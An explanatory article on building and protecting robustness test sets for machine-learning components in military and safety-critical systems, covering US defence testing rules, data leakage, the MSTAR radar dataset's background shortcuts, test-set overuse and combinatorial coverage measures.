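# Robustness test sets and edge-case testing for machine learning in military and safety-critical systems

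## What is a robustness test set, and why do these systems need one?

A robustness test set is data that evaluators choose to test how a machine-learning system performs when conditions differ from those in its training data. For software that recognises objects in camera images, the set might include pictures taken in fog, through a dirty lens or from an unusual height, or pictures of a vehicle painted to fool the software. Evaluators use these sets before a machine-learning system goes into a weapon, aircraft, road vehicle or medical device, and sometimes again afterwards. This testing is part of test and evaluation, the formal process of using measurements to judge whether a system is fit for its intended use.

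For weapons, most public detail comes from the US defence department ("Department of Defense" in its own documents or, in many cases since September 2025, "Department of War"). Two of its documents matter most. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government teams who test a system while engineers are still designing it. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing the complete system under realistic conditions.

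The running example is an invented system in which a small drone carries a camera and a trained model marks any vehicle in the picture for a human operator. The model is the learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. The drone, the radio link, the screen and the operator make up the rest of the system. The developers describe the operating domain, which is the range of conditions in which the system should work, using four factors with three levels each.

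| Factor | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Terrain | desert, forest, town |
| Weather | clear, rain, snow |
| Time of day | day, dusk, night |
| Viewing angle | overhead, oblique, shallow |

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. One of them is snow in the desert at dusk from a shallow angle, and the developers may well have no pictures of it.

### How the detector gets its behaviour

The detector is trained by supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. The developers collect images, and people label where the vehicles are in each one. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions). During training, a learning algorithm runs images through the model, compares the outputs with the labels, computes a score from the differences, and adjusts the parameters to improve that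 score. It repeats this until the score stops improving. Nobody writes down what a truck looks like, and the algorithm's only guidance is the scoring formula, or objective function. If the formula gives a missed truck and a false alarm equal weight, training will trade one for the other.

A function with so many parameters can also fit coincidental patterns in its training images. If every truck in the collection stood beside a hard noon shadow, the model may come to depend on the shadow. This is called overfitting, and developers guard against it by dividing their data.

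Suppose the developers have 20,000 labelled images. They set aside 4,000 as test data (the guidebook gives 10 to 30 percent as the common range) and use the other 16,000 for training and validation. The algorithm fits the model's parameters to the training data. The developers use the validation data, which are held out of that round of training, to choose everything else, such as the number of layers in the network. They often do this by cross-validation. They split the 16,000 images into five parts of 3,200, train on four parts, score the model on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for scoring. They then train the chosen model once more on all 16,000 images and score it on the 4,000 test images.

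Validation scores tend to overstate a system's performance because developers choose the settings that score best on the validation set, and some of that success will be luck. Scores on a test set also become inflated, more slowly, if developers use it repeatedly. This is one reason to have an additional, independent test set, which evaluators keep hidden from the developers and which shares no items with the developers' data.

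Even a test set kept properly separate from the training data covers only the conditions in which the developers collected their data. If they made every flight over one desert in June, a random fifth of their images also comes from that desert in June. A high score on those images is good evidence that the detector works on similar images, but very little evidence that it works over a forest in January.

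### Precision, recall and what an average hides

Suppose evaluators cut some test images into 1,000 tiles, of which 100 contain a vehicle, and get these results:

| | Detector marks a vehicle | Detector marks nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle present | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| No vehicle present | 10 false positives | 890 true negatives |

Precision, the share of the detector's marks that are correct, is 80 / (80 + 10), or 89%. Recall, the share of real vehicles that the detector marks, is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is 970 / 1,000, or 97%.

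Of the three, accuracy makes a detector look best and is the least useful, because so many tiles are empty. A detector that never marked anything would be 90% accurate on these tiles, with a recall of zero. In the guidebook's more extreme example, a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

Developers can usually raise recall by letting the detector mark vehicles on weaker evidence, but this also produces more false positives. Whether that is acceptable depends on the job. For an operator searching for a lost convoy, a false alarm wastes a few seconds, while a miss may mean the convoy isn't found. If someone uses the marks to help choose targets, a false positive may lead them to target a farm building with people in it. The department therefore wants testers to check with the system's intended users that the chosen measures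 reflect what matters to them.

Good measures can still mislead when evaluators report them only as averages. The same 100 vehicles could include 90 in clear weather or rain, of which the detector found 78 (87%), and ten in snow, of which it found two (20%). Overall recall would still be 80%. The snow images form a slice, a subset of test cases that share a condition. This slice contains a tenth of the vehicles but 8 of the 20 misses. Ten vehicles are too few to establish the true recall in snow, but an evaluator who looked only at the 80% would not know to collect more. If a unit used this detector where half the vehicles were in snow, and the two rates held, recall would be about 53%.

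According to the guidebook, errors in machine learning systems in general often do not follow a predictable statistical pattern, and they can appear between tested conditions as well as at the extremes. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, probably with different methods.

### When conditions change

The winter unit's trouble is an example of distribution shift, a statistical difference between the training data and the data the system receives in use. In this case, both contained the same kinds of data, but in different proportions. A shift can also introduce something new, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected their images. Data are out-of-distribution when they differ so much from the training data that the model's training is a poor basis for handling them.

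Shifts happen for ordinary reasons, such as users giving the system a new mission, the enemy adapting, or other conditions changing. They continue after the system is fielded. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance "drift" and look for it by comparing recent inputs with the development data.

A distribution describes the data, while an operating domain is the set of conditions in which the developers promise the system will work. Snow is inside the drone's stated domain. If the training images contain no snow, then snow is out-of-distribution but still inside the domain, and the developers have promised performance in snow without the data to produce it. Thick fog is outside the domain, so a failure there breaks no promise, but operators would still want to know whether the detector degrades gradually as fog thickens or stops working all at once.

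An edge case is a rare or extreme situation, within or near the intended use, in which failure is plausible and matters. One example is a truck half buried in snow beside a shed of the same size. A truck with an unusual number plate is also rare, but it is not an edge case, because there is no reason to expect the detector to miss it from the air.

### Representative cases, natural edge cases and deliberate attacks

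Test cases for a learned component come in three kinds, and a result means something different for each.

Representative cases appear in the test set about as often as they would in use. If most missions take place by day in clear weather, most of the test images show those conditions. A recall of 80% on a representative sample is a reasonable forecast of recall in the field, as long as conditions there resemble those in the sample.

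Testers include natural edge cases because they think the system might fail on them, although nobody arranged the scenes to deceive it. A 40% failure rate on these images doesn't predict how often the detector will fail in use, because a tester who chose harder images could have raised the rate to 60%. Evaluators learn which situations cause the detector to fail, but to estimate the risk they also need to know how often those situations occur.

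An evasion attack is a deliberate attack in which an opponent changes an input or a scene so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The change can be too small for people to notice. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which an image classifier misclassified altered images that people could not tell from the originals. The change can also be a physical object, such as a printed pattern that a crew sticks to a vehicle.

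A detector might miss both a truck with snow on its roof and a truck with a printed sheet on its roof. Weather records give a fair idea of how often the snow will occur, but records can't be used to predict how often the sheet will, because it will become common once the enemy learns that it works. Rarity is therefore some reassurance about natural edge cases but almost none about attacks. An attack result also can't be interpreted without a statement of what the attacker wanted, knew and could change.

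Ordinary test sets consist mainly of representative cases, and a robustness test set adds the other two kinds. Official practice doesn't always separate the two sets. Manual 5000.101 requires a single independent test set to reflect the training conditions, include new out-of-distribution examples, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. This works if evaluators score the parts separately. If they pool them, the total score depends on the mix of cases. For example, a detector that gets 98% of representative cases and 50% of edge cases right scores 93% on a set with 900 representative cases and 100 edge cases, but 74% on a set with 500 of each.

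The guidebook's glossary defines robustness as the ability to avoid unacceptably poor performance "regardless of inputs or mission context". No finite collection of images can establish that. A test set can reveal a failure, or it can support the weaker claim that evaluators found none in the cases they tested.

### Why tests for written software do not carry over directly

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that sends the drone home if its battery falls below 20%. A tester can read the rule, try 19%, 20% and 21%, and reasonably expect 12% to give the same result as 19%. Hand-written software can also have an enormous number of possible inputs, but a tester can see from the code which ones it treats the same way.

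The vehicle detector has no such rule to read. Even a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has about 10 to the power 2,466 possible versions, and the detector's parameters don't divide them into groups that a tester could sample one by one. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page by the department's developmental-test office, states that testers can cover a large space of conditions only if they can describe the limits of performance, interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them, and that machine learning has no underlying theory to justify those steps.

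Chandrasekaran and colleagues add the problem of the test oracle, a reliable source of the right answer. A tester can look up what the battery rule should do in its specification, but for a night picture of a forest, somebody has to know whether there was a truck under the trees. In a planned test flight, the evaluators can park the truck themselves, so the difficulty is sometimes more the expense than whether the answer can be known. The problem is worse for images from real missions. One partial remedy is metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks a relation between outputs instead of a known answer. For example, if the detector marks a vehicle in an image, it should still mark it in the mirror image, although a detector that is wrong about both images can also pass.

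They also list randomness. A finished model with fixed parameters will often give the same output for an identical input, but Manual 5000.101 emphasises the randomness in training, where the same data can yield different models on different runs. Field tests add a second source, since no two flights produce exactly the same pixels and a small change of input can flip the output. Retraining makes this worse because it can change every parameter, whereas a programmer who edits one function can often argue that the others are unaffected. When the parameters change, the old test results no longer describe the model in use.

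The older methods still have uses. The drone's battery rule needs ordinary software tests, and so does AI that consists of hand-written rules, which the guidebook calls "just software". Chandrasekaran and colleagues also describe several software-testing techniques that researchers have successfully adapted for learned components. But when a learned component passes a modest number of tests, we can't infer that it will handle all the cases in between.

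### Who tests a weapon

A learned component may go through all three forms of US defence testing. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines two of them, operational and live-fire testing.

| Kind | What happens | Who runs it | Who oversees selected programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developmental | Tests during design and development find faults and measure performance against specifications | Government test teams, with the developers' own tests alongside | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
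| Operational | Typical military users operate the complete system under realistic combat conditions | Independent operational test agencies, which report directly to the head of their service | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| Live-fire | Testers attack the combat-ready system with realistic threats, or fire it at realistic targets | Organisations that the program manager names | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |

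For the drone, developmental testers would score the detector on stored images and then on the drone's own hardware. Operational testers would give the drone to soldiers and see whether they find vehicles with it, in conditions that must include relevant environmental extremes. Live-fire testing covers physical attacks, such as a shell fired at a tank. Under Manual 5000.101, it must also cover evasion, such as a printed sheet on a truck roof meant to fool the detector, and data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns).

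The manual concentrates on supervised learning and excludes generative AI. For developmental testing, the guidebook is only advice, and the developmental-test office says its formal AI policy is not yet available. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October 2026 watchdog report to Congress in which officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects the auditors surveyed included target recognition.

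Oversight has also decreased. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts in the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 that May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, based on figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for more than one reason. GAO found that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee operational and live-fire testing even for those 173.

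## How is a test set kept truly unseen?

An independent test set loses its value once developers learn something from it that raises their score without improving the system. Locking the files away stops the most obvious leak, but information can also leak through the way people collect and divide the data, and through the scores.

### Who holds the data under Manual 5000.101

Manual 5000.101 distinguishes four kinds of dataset.

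| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developers fit the model to it; nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance | Developers, with access for testers |
| Validation | Developers tune the model's settings on data from the same population as the training data | Developers, with access for testers |
| Test | Both sides assess the finished model, possibly on data from that same population | Developers and testers |
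| Independent test | Testers measure operational performance | Testers only |

The independent set must not share any instance with the other three sets. Testers build it around existing scenarios, such as those the department uses in defence planning, and can use real data, synthetic data or both. The set must include both familiar and out-of-distribution examples. For the drone, these could be desert scenes much like the developers' own, plus some snow scenes and a truck that entered service after the developers stopped collecting data.

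The manual instructs testers to withhold "the test datasets", although it earlier instructs them to share the test dataset with developers. The sensible reading is that testers should share the ordinary test set and withhold the independent one.

The program manager, the operational test agency and the live-fire organisations must together establish a "trusted agent" who helps develop and maintain the test data. The testers and this agent choose the independent data, which the testers withhold from the developers. The manual also requires program managers to give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications, and testers help write that access into contracts. Testers need the training data to check whether they overlap with the test data. One weakness is that the program manager, who has to deliver the system, also helps choose the agent who maintains the test data that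 could delay it.

Under the manual, the independent set should also become more comprehensive over time, and planners should define that growth in the requirements and test plans. Planning it in advance makes it harder to add easy cases after a bad result.

As of July 2026, the department had not revised these rules. The Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, has entries from that month and still shows the manual with its original date, 9 December 2024, and no changes. The developmental-testing guidebook may change sooner. Slides for a webinar by CSIAC (2025), a defence department information centre, include an invitation to help write version 2.

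### Dividing old data or collecting new data

Under the guidebook's approach, developers set aside part of their data collection for testing. They may then divide that part into a test set for themselves and one or more independent sets for outside testers. Someone should then check that the parts are statistically similar and that each is large and varied enough. The guidebook calls it a best practice for testers to take part in the split, and says testers should insist on accrediting the independent data, which means formally accepting them as fit for a particular use. When the guidebook came out, though, the department had issued no official guidance on how to meet its own requirements for checking and accrediting data.

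This advice is hard to reconcile with the manual's requirement for out-of-distribution examples, because statistically similar portions all have the same gaps. The developers may also have looked through the whole collection before anyone divided it. A portion of their data can serve well as the shared test set, but the independent set needs data from separate flights.

### Frames and flights

Developers can also follow the rule against common instances and still test on images nearly identical to their own. Suppose the 20,000 images in the running example are video frames, 500 from each of 40 flights, saved at two frames a second. The developers pick 4,000 frames at random for testing. No frame is in both sets, but each frame had an 80% chance of staying in the developers' portion, so the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours is there is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. That neighbour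 shows the same truck beside the same bush, half a second earlier or later, so a model that had only memorised its training frames would do well on this test.

The alternative is to set aside eight whole flights, which also gives 4,000 images. Now no test frame has a neighbour in the training data. The score will probably be lower, and it will be a better forecast of what happens on the next flight. (Near-duplicates also mean that 4,000 frames carry less information than 4,000 separate scenes, however people split them.)

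Separate flights can still share a site or a truck. To test the detector on an unfamiliar truck in an unfamiliar place, evaluators have to hold out both. With five sites and ten trucks, there are 50 pairings. If evaluators hold out one site and two trucks, the developers keep 4 × 8 = 32 pairings and the strict test has only 1 × 2 = 2. The other 16 pair a familiar site with an unfamiliar truck, or the reverse. Evaluators can use them to see whether new trucks or new places cause more trouble, but developers can't train on them. Setting these 16 aside removes a lot of flight data from training, which a random split doesn't require.

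### Leaks through preparation and labels

Data leakage means that information about the test data reaches the model by a route that won't exist in use. Shared preprocessing is one such route. The guidebook lists the usual preparation steps as cleaning, transforming, normalising, augmenting and then partitioning, and following that order literally will leak information. Augmenting can include blending two real images into a synthetic one. If the blend lands in the training set and one of the original images lands in the test set, the model trains on part of a test image. Normalising can also leak, for example when developers adjust every image using the average brightness of all 20,000, though that leak is usually tiny. Developers can avoid these leaks by splitting the data first, computing any averages from the training images alone, and applying them unchanged to the test images.

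Label leakage occurs when an input contains an accidental clue to its own label. If the drone's operators zoomed in whenever they spotted a truck, the detector could learn to report a truck in any zoomed-in picture. Splitting by flight doesn't help, because the operators did this on every flight.

The answer key can also be biased towards the model. Labellers often save time by starting from a model's detections and correcting the mistakes they notice. If they overlook a truck that the model also missed, the key shows an empty field and the model's miss counts as correct. Evaluators can avoid this by labelling from scratch, or by parking the trucks themselves and logging their positions.

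Evaluators can check for accidental clues by removing the object from the picture and seeing whether the model still gets the answer right. Radar researchers have done this for years with the MSTAR dataset.

### MSTAR and the grass around the tanks

Sandia National Laboratories collected the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset in the 1990s for two US military research agencies. The public version has synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of ten vehicle types, including T-72 tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. SAR combines echoes received along an aircraft's path into a picture, and it works at night and through cloud. Each image has one vehicle in the middle, and the echoes from the ground around it are called clutter.

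Researchers test on MSTAR under two kinds of conditions. Under the standard operating condition, models train on radar images taken at 17 degrees below horizontal and are tested on images taken at 15 degrees. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) notes that the serial numbers match, so the test images show the same individual vehicles as the training images. Extended operating conditions involve bigger changes. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for instance, models train at 17 degrees and are tested on images taken at up to 45 degrees, or on different versions of the T-72. Researchers have created further variants of both conditions, according to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), so two papers that report results under "extended"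 conditions may have run different tests.

Deep networks now score about 99% under the standard condition. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces doubts about such scores to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods did well by exploiting clutter that the training and test images shared. Belloni and colleagues later blanked out the clutter in test images, and a trained model's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, nearly as far as the 27% it reached when they blanked out the vehicle instead. These figures probably overstate the model's dependence on clutter, since a half-blank image is unlike anything it trained on. Zhou and colleagues avoided that problem by training a network on clutter alone. Its accuracy was over 40%, compared with 10% for guessing.

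Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the scenes are all flat grassland, but the height, density and wetness of the plants affect the radar echo. For each vehicle type, the training and test images had similar ground texture and similar brightness of the vehicle relative to its surroundings, so a model could identify a tank from the grass around it.

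They measured each region's contribution with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among players. Let v be the model's score for the correct vehicle type when it sees only the listed regions and noise fills the rest. With three regions, clutter (C), target (T) and shadow (S), the clutter's value is:

1/3 [v(C) − v(nothing)] + 1/6 [v(C,T) − v(T)] + 1/6 [v(C,S) − v(S)] + 1/3 [v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

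Each bracket is the gain from adding clutter to the regions already in the model's input, and the weights average this gain over every order in which the regions could be added. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27% and 50% of the total. The network at 50% also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so choosing a model by its MSTAR score would have meant choosing the one that relied most on clutter. When the researchers randomly rescaled the clutter's brightness so that it no longer differed between vehicle types, the clutter's contribution fell, but the larger networks still used its texture.

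Shaya repeated the clutter test with a modern network. When trained and tested on images with the central 96 by 96 pixels blacked out, which left a frame only 16 pixels wide, the network still got 73.3% right. Another copy, given only the central part with the vehicle, got 98.5%. A model can therefore score high from the vehicle alone and fairly high from the background alone, so the usual 99% doesn't show which it is using.

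A newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, with both a random split and a split by scene. The random split has the same fault as the random split of drone frames, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, as Shaya notes. With the vehicle removed from the images, a network still got 63.3% right on the random split, against 2.5% for guessing. For the split by scene, Shaya tested networks trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes, using both held-out images from those scenes and images from factory, urban and woodland scenes.

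| What the network saw | Held-out images, same scenes | New scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

A developer who tested only on held-out images from the same scenes would have expected about 97%. In new scenes the network did better without the background than with it, so the background was causing errors. But the background can't explain the whole drop, because the vehicle-only network also lost 64 points. The new scenes were more cluttered, and the "vehicle only" square was 80 pixels wide while a typical vehicle's box was about 45, so some ground remained in view.

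Pretraining on more radar images did not fix the problem. Shaya also tried SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them. It matched the first network on whole MSTAR images and was more accurate on the background alone, at 79.2%. This result covers only one model and one training recipe, but it is evidence against the idea that radar-specific pretraining teaches a network to attend to the vehicle.

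MSTAR is still in use. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about images, and calls it a key benchmark of the past three decades. The review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) warns that high accuracies in the field often reflect optimisation for a particular dataset.

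### How a test set wears out

That kind of optimisation can happen even when nobody sees the test images. Suppose the independent set contains 400 vehicles and the detector's true recall is 80%. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, so chance alone will typically move the measured recall by about two percentage points. If the developers submit 50 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the best score will average about 84.5%. Real versions share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but picking the highest score still favours versions that were lucky.

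Scores can even reveal the answers. Take 1,000 image tiles, half of them with vehicles, and a program that guesses at random. Each set of guesses will be right on about 50% of the tiles, give or take 1.6 points. Submit 400 such sets, reverse every answer in the ones that scored below 50%, and let all 400 vote on each tile. The vote will be right on about 69% of these tiles, and on 50% of any others. The program has learned nothing about vehicles. Few developers would do this on purpose, but keeping the changes that raise the score and dropping the ones that lower it is a milder version of the same procedure. (Language models have a cruder form of the problem, when published test questions turn up in their training text.)

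The simplest remedy is to limit how many versions of the detector the evaluators will score. They can also report less, for example only whether the detector passed.

A more elaborate remedy is the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015. A program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data. If the two agree within a fixed tolerance, the developers get only the training score. If they disagree, the developers get the hidden score with random noise added. The program releases a fixed number of these noisy scores, after which the hidden data can no longer be used for testing. This would defeat the voting trick, because random guesses score about 50% on both sets and the developers would almost never see a hidden score.

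The method is less suited to the kind of independent test set the manual describes, because it assumes that the training and hidden data come from the same distribution. If evaluators have deliberately added snow to the hidden data, the scores on the two sets will differ from the start and the budget will soon run out. Large networks can also score near 100% on their own training images, so evaluators would have to compare the hidden-set scores with validation scores instead. They could apply the method to the part of the hidden set that resembles the training data and limit how often they use the rest.

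Eventually the evaluators need new data. They can fly new missions, keep a few of the old images for comparison, and give the rest to the developers for training. Researchers built ImageNetV2, a new test set for a much-used photo benchmark, out of the same concern. The manual calls for the test set to grow, but this helps only if evaluators score the new images separately. If recall keeps rising on the old images but not on new ones of similar difficulty, the developers have probably overfitted to the old ones.

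Evaluators can also have an outside body hold the test set. In July 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards institute, launched a voluntary programme in which data owners submit datasets that nobody else can access and developers submit models. NIST runs the models and publishes their scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and video events (NIST, *FAQs*), and NIST plans to handle sensitive but unclassified operational data later. Holding the data this way keeps it out of training sets, but a developer who submits often enough can still learn from the scores.

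### What to tell the developers

It is usually better for evaluators to describe the conditions in which a model failed than to release the test images it missed. A recall score of 71% alone gives developers little to act on. If they also learn that most misses came in snow at shallow angles, they can collect snow images, and the improvement should carry over to snow that nobody has tested. If they receive the missed images, they may fix those images and little else. But even without the images, a separate score for each of the drone's 81 combinations of conditions would give developers 81 numbers to tune against every time.

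With more money, evaluators can collect two test sets in the same way on different flights, give one to the developers for diagnosis and keep the other secret for the decision about fielding. The manual's shared test set could be used for diagnosis if it contained enough hard cases. During development, finding faults should generally take priority over secrecy, provided everyone treats the data used as no longer unseen. The final decision should rest on the secret set, because a leaked test can't support a claim about unseen conditions.

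Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test set harder to find. If a labeller overlooked a truck under the trees and the detector found it, the detection counts as a false positive, and developers who can't see the image can't point out the error. The trusted agent could ask a second labeller to review cases where the detector and the labels disagree, along with a sample where they agree, so that the corrections don't all favour the detector. Outsiders found the clutter problem in MSTAR by blacking out the tanks, which they could do because the images were public. Evaluators who keep a test set secret have to run such checks themselves.

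## How do evaluators decide which conditions to cover?

A secret test set can still omit conditions such as snow. To find such gaps, evaluators need a written description of the operating domain and a method for choosing cases from it. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to define the "operational space" and to develop a rationale for the system's performance across all of it, but lets them choose the method.

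### Writing down the operating domain

Evaluators usually start from the mission. For the drone, they would ask the unit where it expects to look for vehicles, in which months and from what height, and ask the engineers what affects the image, such as low sun or rain on the lens. A factor belongs on the list if it varies between missions and could plausibly change the detector's output. According to the manual, a mission-based risk assessment should also inform the test strategy, so conditions where a miss could lead to deaths should get more attention than those where it would cause a minute's delay.

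Makers of automated road vehicles call this description an operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes a definition that includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. A lane-keeping system's domain might be daylight driving on motorways with painted lines. Road engineers often sort the contents of a scene into six layers: the road, roadside structures, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as map updates. An evaluator who used these layers as a checklist would notice that the drone's four factors don't include temporary changes, such as a camouflage net, or other moving objects.

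A table of factors is also hard to use when the number of objects varies between scenes. One scene may contain no trucks and another five, each with its own position. Engineers then often use an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur, their properties and the relations between them. In Wiesbrock's railway example, a track consists of three to seven sections, and each section has a length, a curvature and a direction.

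Speed and height are continuous, so evaluators have to divide them into ranges. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) give the example of a car's brakes, with speeds divided into 0–5, 5–30, 30–80 and 80–200 km/h. A tester who tries only 35 km/h in the 30–80 range assumes that 72 km/h would give the same result. Testers call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis.

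For a learned component, Wiesbrock relaxes the hypothesis. Evaluators should keep dividing a range until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout it. If the drone's detector finds 70% of vehicles in light snow and 30% in heavy snow, "snow" should be split into two levels. Wiesbrock concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the divisions as fine as is practical. Doubling the levels for each factor from three to six would increase the drone's combinations from 81 to 1,296.

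### Design of experiments and failures between test points

Design of experiments is a family of statistical methods for choosing which combinations of conditions to test, so that a few runs reveal the effect of each factor. For example, testers might fly a drone at two heights, by day and at night, and measure recall.

| | 100 metres | 300 metres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day | 90% | 80% |
| Night | 80% | 50% |

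Extra height lowers the result by 10 percentage points by day and 30 at night. Testers who started from the daytime flight at 100 metres and changed one factor at a time would have skipped the last flight and predicted 70% for it by adding the two separate losses. With all four results, they can fit a formula to estimate results in conditions they did not fly. For example, a straight line between the two night results gives 65% at 200 metres.

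That estimate assumes that performance changes continuously between tested points and that the scatter at those points is a fair guide to the size of the errors in between. The defence department's 2025 guidebook explains why both assumptions are usually safe for physical systems. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. They also know that voice conversations deteriorate sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine learning, no theory predicts such thresholds, so failures can occur anywhere in the domain.

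The detector might find trucks from heights of 180 and 220 metres but miss them from 200, perhaps because of how the software resizes the picture at that height. The guidebook concludes that design of experiments tends to make learned systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behaviour.

The guidebook says testers might still use design of experiments to estimate average performance, because a few scattered failures change an average very little. To find the worst case, it recommends sequential testing, in which each result determines the next test. If the detector misses a truck at 200 metres, testers try 195 and 205, then other angles and backgrounds, until they know how far the problem extends. Software can automate this search, but the guidebook notes that the available tools all assume an accredited simulation, so testers still have to confirm in flight that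 the failures are real. For some models, mathematical analysis can also put a limit on the worst error.

### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing starts from the observation that, in ordinary software, interactions among a limited number of components cause nearly all failures (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*). If most faults appear when two particular settings coincide, testers can find them by trying every pair of settings rather than every full combination.

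A t-way combination is a choice of levels for t of the factors. "Snow at night" is a 2-way combination, or pair. Let D be a dataset, D_t the set of t-way combinations that occur in it at least once, and U_t the set of all valid t-way combinations. With vertical bars for the number of members in a set, the t-way combinatorial coverage of D is:

coverage = |D_t| / |U_t|

The drone's four factors can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of levels, so |U_2| is 54. (If the evaluators ruled out snow in the desert as impossible, it would be 53.) Each test case contains six pairs, one for each pairing of factors, so covering 54 takes at least nine cases. These nine are enough:

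| Terrain | Weather | Time | Angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| desert | clear | day | overhead |
| desert | rain | dusk | oblique |
| desert | snow | night | shallow |
| forest | clear | dusk | shallow |
| forest | rain | night | overhead |
| forest | snow | day | oblique |
| town | clear | night | oblique |
| town | rain | day | shallow |
| town | snow | dusk | overhead |

Each row would be a flight with many images, since one picture per condition reveals almost nothing about recall.

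Pairwise coverage is now 100%, but these flights cover only 36 of the 108 possible triples and 9 of the 81 full combinations. Snow in the desert at dusk from a shallow angle is missing, even though every pair within it appears in the table. If the detector fails only when snow, dusk and a shallow angle coincide, these flights won't reveal the failure. Covering all the triples would take 27 flights.

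It is an open question whether testing pairs of conditions is enough for a learned component. The evidence about small interactions comes from hand-written software, and an image contains far more than four things that could interact. The guidebook lists covering arrays, the technical name for tables like this one, among the standard techniques that may fail to capture the range of a learned system's behaviour.

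### Comparing the test data with the training data

Coverage of the whole domain leaves out what the model trained on. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure that compares two datasets directly. If T is the test data and S the training data, the set-difference coverage is:

set-difference coverage = |T_t \ S_t| / |T_t|

The top line counts the t-way combinations that occur in the test data and not in the training data. The result is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the test data, and 1 if they contain none. (The name is confusing, because a high value means that the training data cover little of the test data.)

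Suppose the drone's training data contain 45 of the 54 pairs and the test data contain 50, of which 8 are absent from training. Ordinary coverage is 45/54, or 83%, for the training data and 50/54, or 93%, for the test data. Set-difference coverage is 8/50, or 16%. The two datasets share 42 pairs, so the training data have 3 that the test data lack. Swapping the roles of the datasets therefore gives 3/45, or about 7%. Together the datasets contain 53 pairs, and evaluators would find the missing one only by checking against the full list.

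The 16% does not measure the detector's error rate, since the detector might handle all eight new pairs well and fail on a familiar one. The figures also don't depend on how many pictures show each pair, so one picture of snow at night counts as much as a thousand. They cover only the factors on the list. Truck colour is not one of them, so the figures would be the same whether the trucks in both datasets were all green or came in ten colours.

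Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to define criteria for adequate testing, and it gives two examples that can be measured as coverage. One is how similar the test data is to the training data, which set-difference coverage measures. The other is whether the dataset contains the feature interactions found in the operational environment, which evaluators can check by comparing the test set with images from real missions. If a month of missions contains 40 feature pairs and the test set lacks two of them, 5% of the pairs met in use went untested. The manual sets no target for either criterion.

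### Too familiar or too strange

A pair of levels describes an image only coarsely. Evaluators can also compare datasets by measuring how far each test image lies from the training images. Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, measure this distance using the model's internal activity. They argue that a good test input is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising compared to training data".

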